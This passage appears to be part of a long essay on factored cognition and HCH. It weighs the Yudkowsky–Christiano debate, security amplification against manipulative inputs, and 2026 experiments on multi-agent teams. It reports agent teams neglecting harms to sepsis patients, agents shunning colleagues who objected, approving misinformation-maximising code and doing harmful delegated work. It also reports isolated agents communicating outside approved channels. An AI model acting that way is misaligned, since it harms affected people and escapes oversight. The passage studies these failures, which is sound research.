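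For each piece of work, the orchestrator chose a subagent's role, instructions, background notes, files and type of model. The subagent could not see the orchestrator's conversation, but it could consult a shared collection of about 450 notes on successful methods, false statements and abandoned attempts, as well as a "blueprint" that set out the whole argument in ordinary mathematics. Subagents working in parallel edited different files. The shared notes and blueprint, which a strict tree of questions and answers lacks, did much to keep the pieces consistent.

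Lean could confirm that a proof was correct, but not that it proved the intended theorem. The agents at first assumed two convenient normalisations,

ΣAᵢAᵢ† = I and ΣAᵢ†Aᵢ = I,

where † means transposing a matrix and taking complex conjugates. Either one is usually available, but both together hold only for a much smaller class of states. The proof was valid and the theorem too narrow, and by the time anyone noticed, many later results depended on the assumption.

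A second mistake concerned blocks of matrices that occur twice, with weights +1 and −1. Together they contribute a factor of

1 + (−1)ᴺ

for a chain of N particles, which is 2 when N is even and 0 when N is odd. The agents had treated such factors as a single power or as settling down to a non-zero limit. Again, Lean accepted a proof that covered only some of the intended cases.

People found problems like these by reviewing the blueprint with help from other agents. Each of the six rounds of review turned up 10 to 30 issues. The reviewers pointed out what was wrong with a statement and left the agents to repair it. People wrote no Lean code, but they chose the theorem, supplied the main research papers when a single review article wasn't enough, and created new roles when work got stuck.

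This is an encouraging example of oversight, because the reviewers could supervise tens of thousands of lines of proof through a 150-page document. But they were not limited overseers in the sense amplification requires. Cirac had co-written the main papers on the theorem, and Lean checked all the steps the reviewers didn't read. Someone who didn't know the subject would probably have missed the narrow assumptions, since the proofs themselves were correct.

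The project does resemble HCH in one way, because each session was limited in what it could see. Lu and colleagues say that no context could hold the research papers, the blueprint and the growing library at once, so no single session could have done the whole job. But the models had the necessary concepts. Early on, without any papers, they proved a special case by a route that is not standard in the field. A single agent that repeatedly cleared its context and continued from the same notes might also have finished, though more slowly. Nobody tried this, so the project can't show how much using a group of agents helped.

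Lu and colleagues also report that the orchestrator came up with its own ways of dividing work, including searching the library before attempting a proof. However, their published prompt includes instructions to do that and to hand out independent results simultaneously. These instructions may describe habits that the orchestrator had already developed, but the final system did not have to discover them.

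### Selected tasks and builders' reports

Formal proofs are unusually easy to divide among agents. Once someone has stated a lemma precisely, one agent can prove it while another uses it, and Lean will reject a faulty proof of either result. No similar checker can catch errors in a comparison of two transit designs. A successful formalisation is therefore weak evidence that orchestrators can handle questions whose pieces are hard to define or check.

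Published accounts also come mostly from the people who built the systems, who have more reason to write up a success than a failure. The summary of *AOrchestra* reports a 16 per cent improvement over the strongest competing system when AOrchestra runs on Gemini 3 Flash. The summary omits the paper's finding that, with DeepSeek-V3.2, a simple coding agent solved 84 per cent of software repairs on the first attempt and AOrchestra solved 76 per cent.

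### The 2023 dispute about language-model agents

In 2023, when the best-known language-model agents were experimental programs such as Auto-GPT, participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether such agents were evidence for factored cognition. One participant thought AI was developing much as supporters of factored cognition would hope, because models did better when they reasoned in steps that people could follow, divided problems in simple ways and used tools as people do. The participant expected this advantage to grow, and gave a 50 per cent chance that dividing work among processes with separate contexts would obviously help about as much as step-by-step reasoning.

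A sceptic replied that reasoning step by step in one context isn't factored cognition, and knew of no natural task on which handing subproblems to separate processes beat a good prompt. Someone suggested Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing programs. Its performance depended on several components. The sceptic accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI could get similar results mainly by training the model.

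Later systems provide the examples the sceptic asked for. In the controlled comparisons, groups of agents did much better than single agents on financial analysis, and an expert's plan greatly improved GPT-5's results on share-price problems. But separate contexts have not produced a general gain that clearly matches that from step-by-step reasoning. In MS-Eval, the largest improvement was ten points, two models got worse, and some of the improvement came without subagents. The 50 per cent forecast had no deadline, so it could still come true.

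Strong models also need less elaborate software around them than the agents of 2023 did. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* tested recent models on 100 programming and command-line tasks. The models did about as well with a single command-line tool and no general instructions as in Claude Code or Codex, often at half the cost or less. This fits the sceptic's view that training would matter more than scaffolding, but it also fits the other side's view, because the models still solved the tasks by writing and chaining ordinary commands that a person could read. The study doesn't test delegation well, because the rules in both Claude Code and Codex discourage it.

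The two sides mainly argued about whether dividing a problem improves a capable model's work. HCH also needs groups to reach an understanding that no member has. On this point, the sceptic observed that language models know about far more subjects than any person, and that they did not acquire this knowledge by combining small steps of human reasoning. As long as training supplies most of the concepts a task requires, developers have little reason to build a tree that could work them out from scratch, and observers will have few chances to see whether one can.

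## Whether good conduct of the parts carries over to the whole

A group of agents can do better work than one agent and still behave worse. The last of amplification's five claims is that if the parts behave well, the whole will too. Christiano never expected this to happen automatically, and in several recent experiments it didn't, even though the parts were copies of one model that behaved well on its own.

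### What a worker's good intentions can reach

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky argued that a system of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned, so the case for amplification needs a further assumption. He expected Christiano to agree on this point. Yudkowsky compared the workers to the man in Searle's Chinese room. If someone asks the room in Chinese what it would like to eat, the man's own tastes don't affect the order, because he doesn't know that anyone has asked about food. Similarly, a worker's good intentions apply only to what the worker understands. Good people operating the parts of a Turing machine might be free to break its rules whenever their conscience tells them to, but that freedom doesn't help if they can't tell whether the machine is designing something helpful or harmful.

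Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on aligned parts alone. In his view, systems become misaligned because something in them optimizes for the wrong goal. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out harmful optimization together. For example, a large enough group might in effect search for whatever its members approve of most. Yudkowsky expected a powerful search like this to find ways of manipulating the members, and Christiano accepted that amplification would fail in that case.

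Christiano later tied the scheme's alignment to understanding as well. According to *Towards formalizing universality*, it largely depends on whether HCH is, by the post's standard, better informed than any simpler computation. A tree that knows everything a process inside it knows has a chance of noticing when that process is doing harm. This is close to Yudkowsky's position, except that the tree as a whole has to understand what is going on and no single worker has to. Good conduct of the whole therefore depends on whether a group can understand what none of its members does.

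Christiano also uses "aligned" narrowly, for a system that tries to do what its user wants, even if it fails. If a failure would also occur with a trustworthy human, or a large group of them, in the AI's place, he doesn't count it as an alignment problem. Most experiments on groups of agents measure harmful results, which can come from alignment problems or from these other failures.

### The cheapest route

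Suppose one copy in the tree that compares two transit designs has 15 minutes to find the route with the lowest land costs. She correctly answers that the eastern route would save 40 million. The land is cheap because the tenants there have few legal protections, and 300 households would lose their homes, but her question was only about cost. The copy above her adds the figure to the construction budget, and the copy at the top recommends the eastern route. Each copy behaved acceptably, but none would have chosen this result if she had seen all of it.

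No part of the tree was trying to evict anyone, so by Christiano's standard this may be an honest mistake. An additional subquestion, asking who would be worse off, could have caught it. The danger is greater if the copy at the top asks for a thousand variations of the route and picks the cheapest. That search favours routes whose harms don't appear in the budget, although nobody intended that. This is the kind of optimization Christiano wants to keep out of the tree.

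Yudkowsky's objection has much less force against an orchestrator with four strong subagents, because each subagent can read both designs in full and would recognise the evictions as a harm. But the orchestrator doesn't follow Christiano's recipe, since its model became strong through other kinds of training. If that training produced any harmful optimization, every copy has it before the work begins.

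Amplification must also preserve good conduct when a model learns from the group's answers. Yudkowsky saw real promise in learning by imitation, because an exact imitation of a good person would also be good. Ordinary training by results doesn't ensure good conduct. It can reward a program for solving a Rubik's Cube, but it can't easily reward it for doing only that, so the program might also use the computer's memory to send out radio signals. Yudkowsky doubted that an inexact imitation would be much safer, because a model that people merely can't tell from a human could still do anything they can't detect.

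Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible. He hoped instead to have a smarter overseer, with some insight into the model's reasoning, check for side effects. He also hoped to find the situations in which a model would behave worst. He considered both problems hard and said he would largely give up hope if either proved impossible. An orchestrator whose answers nobody trains on can't provide evidence about this part of the claim.

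### A hired worker, a lookup table and a manual

The AI safety researcher William Saunders thought people often trust HCH for the wrong reason because of how they picture the person in it, and he described three ways of picturing that person.

The first is Bob, a worker hired online. He sees one question, thinks briefly, asks other workers subquestions and writes an answer. If the system is safe, it is because Bob means well and thinks like a human, and because he sends messages in ordinary language that other people can read.

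In the second picture, a research team led by Alice has listed 100 million possible questions. For each one, the team has written the subquestions to ask and a little code to combine the answers. Nobody answers questions while the system is running, so the safety of this lookup table comes entirely from the team's design and testing.

The third picture covers cases where the table would be too long to write. Nobody could list the German translation of every ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them. Alice's team therefore writes a manual for dividing questions, and Bob studies it and applies its rules. Safety comes mostly from the team, which has run many experiments to learn how people like Bob use the manual.

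Saunders thought that Bob's good intentions were not enough, because a large group of Bobs might hand control to an unsafe process without noticing. A commenter objected that the table and the manual give up one of amplification's main attractions, because researchers who have to anticipate every important error in reasoning would have to solve the whole problem in advance. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that a team could add a lot of redundancy, such as a thousand extra questions that check whether an answer makes sense, and that Bob can cope with a misspelled question that isn't in any table.

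People who argue that copies of an aligned model must form an aligned system are using the first picture, with the model as Bob. Some of the most reliable groups of models are closer to the third picture. In the million-move puzzle and the share-price problems, researchers supplied the method and the copies carried it out. An orchestrator's good conduct may be due as much to its developer's instructions as to the model's character, in which case different instructions could produce different conduct.

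### Giving workers less to read

Even a trustworthy person will behave badly after reading certain things, such as a clever threat or a persuasive bad argument. A vote among copies doesn't help, because the same text misleads all of them. In October 2016 Christiano proposed "security amplification", which aims to make these inputs harder to find. He measured security by the difficulty of the search, since an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If each round made the search ten times harder, six rounds would make it a million times harder.

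His method prevents any worker from reading the whole input. Suppose Hugh behaves badly whenever he sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The system gives each word of a message to a different copy of Hugh. A copy higher up learns only that there is a sentence of several words, and asks the copies below about them. One replies that its word negates what follows, and another that its word means taking part in a game. Together the copies can work out that someone isn't doing something, although none has seen the phrase. An attacker now has to get a copy to come up with the phrase on its own, and the copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random. The method wouldn't help if Hugh reacted badly to something as common as "one more".

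Small inputs are also easier to test. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word messages, as many as there are questions in Alice's table, and a computer could try them all on a model that imitates Hugh. With the same vocabulary, the number of possible 128,000-word messages has more than half a million digits.

Bad arguments are harder to handle than bad phrases, because somebody has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested splitting up this judgment too, so that one copy could ask whether a conclusion follows from two premises without itself reading all three statements. Other copies could then review whether the steps should have been convincing. The method would fail if a wrong argument remained convincing at every level of review, but Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example. He later added that the method can't work on its own, though he still found the basic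 approach plausible.

Protecting each worker from manipulation may not protect the whole tree. A critic pointed out that such a tree can probably run any program, so a malicious input might make it run a harmful program hidden from the workers, each of whom performs one innocent step. Following a suggestion from Saunders, the critic added that workers who see less are less likely to notice the attack. As Yudkowsky's argument makes clear, the limits that security amplification uses to protect workers from manipulation also keep them from understanding what they are helping to do.

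Orchestrators give their workers far more to read than limited overseers would get. A subagent may go through dozens of web pages that nobody has checked. If a malicious page misleads it, that is a reason to try smaller inputs and doesn't show that they fail. If the subagent resists, it may be because it is a strong model. Small inputs also protect workers only if no other messages reach them. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated outside approved channels.

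### Selection for persuasive messages

Wentworth's main worry about the conduct of a large tree is that the messages reaching the top will be the most persuasive of an enormous number. This can happen without an attacker, even if every worker is honest and trying to help. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question and reply with an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is convincing, the next person passes it up, whether or not it is true. A huge tree produces many such messages, and people at every level choose which ones to pass on.

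A small calculation shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose every question leads to ten subquestions and there are five levels below the person at the top, with 100,000 workers on the lowest. One in a hundred of their answers contains an ordinary mistake, which each person above has a 20 per cent chance of accepting and passing on. One in 100,000 contains an exceptionally persuasive falsehood, which each person accepts 90 per cent of the time. If a share f of the lowest answers contains a false claim, each question has k subquestions, each person accepts the claim with probability p, and there are d levels below the top, the expected number of such claims accepted at the top is

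f(kp)ᵈ.

For ordinary mistakes this is 0.01 × 2⁵ = 0.32, and for persuasive falsehoods it is 0.00001 × 9⁵ = 0.59. The falsehoods started out a thousand times rarer but are nearly twice as common at the top. With one more level, the figures are 0.64 and 5.3. Adding levels reduces the number of false claims only if kp is less than 1, which here means each person must reject more than 90 per cent of them.

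The calculation treats each person's decision as independent, but copies of one person think alike, so an argument that has convinced one Hugh will probably convince the next. On the other hand, workers could follow a rule to discard any answer that doesn't address the question, which would stop Wentworth's example at the first step. They could also judge a claim in a different form from the one that convinced the copy below, as Christiano proposed for bad arguments.

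One commenter suggested that a tree with free labour could spend 90 or even 99 per cent of it on checking workers and improving how they reason. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do that work itself, and that it seemed about as hard as the alignment problem. He was more receptive to a suggestion that workers be allowed to run experiments, since a test may expose a persuasive falsehood. He also thought that copies of himself would watch for this kind of selection, though he wasn't confident, and he was much more pessimistic about most other people. Shah agreed that selection could become a major problem, but didn't think the evidence from real organisations showed that it would make groups not worth using.

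### Consultants and programmers

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared groups of Claude agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical conduct. Ten were consulting proposals based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The table shows how many points lower the groups scored on ethics than a single copy of the same model, on a scale of 0 to 100.

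| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 48 | 5 |
| Sepsis treatment | 15 | 1 |
| News recommendations | 14 | 14 |

With Opus 4.1, the groups also did better on the business goals. Single agents refused consulting requests more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores. An AI grader scored the proposals. People who rated 74 of them without knowing which system wrote each one also judged the groups' proposals less ethical.

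The transcripts show how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering those concerns. Some agents then stopped emailing the colleagues who had objected. In one software run, an agent proposed a method that would maximise misinformation, and a second agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

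Results with OpenAI's models were less clear. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, but single copies of GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores, and GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the instructions for working in a group.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. They reused the two software tasks, with one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. In the sepsis task, the software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The budget allowed for treating at most 14, enough to catch half the cases. The software could not meet both goals,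 so the agents had to decide which to give up.

With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one copy behaves, or even from how the same team behaves on another task.

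### Nobody's job

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than single agents. The next table shows how many percentage points better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, averaged over the models, and how much of that improvement remained after accounting for the three behaviours.

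| Arrangement | Improvement in sepsis cases caught | Improvement not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the document before dividing the work, and it seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own modules. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The explanation is weaker for news recommendations, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

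Unlike workers in HCH, each of these programmers was a copy of a model that could build the whole system alone and notice that it would miss sick patients. Yudkowsky's argument about understanding therefore doesn't explain why the teams did worse. Dividing the work gave each copy a reason not to look for this harm, and some copies that did see it treated it as outside their assignment.

A third experiment is closer to his argument. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 harmful requests to each of six models, first alone and then as a pair in which one copy could delegate to another. The second copy saw only the first copy's instructions, not the original request. Four of the models carried out more of the requests in full as pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 carried out fewer. Sometimes the first copy left the harmful purpose out of its instructions,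 and the second copy still did harmful work. The first copy was also under added pressure to finish the task, so delegation may not account for the whole increase. The results for Claude and Kimi show that delegation can also reduce compliance, since a second copy is another chance to refuse.

Groups can also change their members' opinions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), most models were more willing to approve harming one person to save several after discussing the dilemma than when judging it alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that models playing a simple coordination game can develop shared biases that none of them has individually, and that the effect doesn't grow steadily with group size.

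Much larger groups are no safer from conformity. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely a model was to adopt an opinion as more of the group came to hold it. Across groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size, while the model's own leaning tended to matter less. HCH's workers don't see what a majority thinks, so conformity is a greater risk for agents that share a discussion than for a strict tree of questions and answers.

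### From one copy's conduct to the group's

Copies of an aligned model do not necessarily form an aligned system. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that changing the order in which agents with the same ethical instructions speak can change the outcome dramatically. A well-behaved model is still a better starting point than a badly behaved one, and upgrading from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on two of Shen and colleagues' three kinds of task. But developers can only find out whether the gap has closed by testing the group.

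Misbehavior by orchestrated agents is also poor evidence that HCH is unsafe. The agents in the consulting and software experiments had a business goal that they could reach by behaving worse, and Christiano's argument depends on avoiding that kind of pressure. Their models had also been through other training, whereas HCH consists of people. It would be stronger evidence against HCH if agents without a competing goal behaved worse in groups because narrow questions left out something that mattered. The neglected ethical concerns in the consulting proposals suggest that such omissions can happen, as with the tenants on the eastern route.

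The remedy that worked may not carry over to HCH either. A safety lead helped because one copy could run the finished software, understand what it did to patients and change any part of it. No worker in HCH can understand the whole result. The woman at the top of the transit tree could ask whether the recommended design would harm anyone, but she would have to rely on more copies, each with 15 minutes, for the answer.
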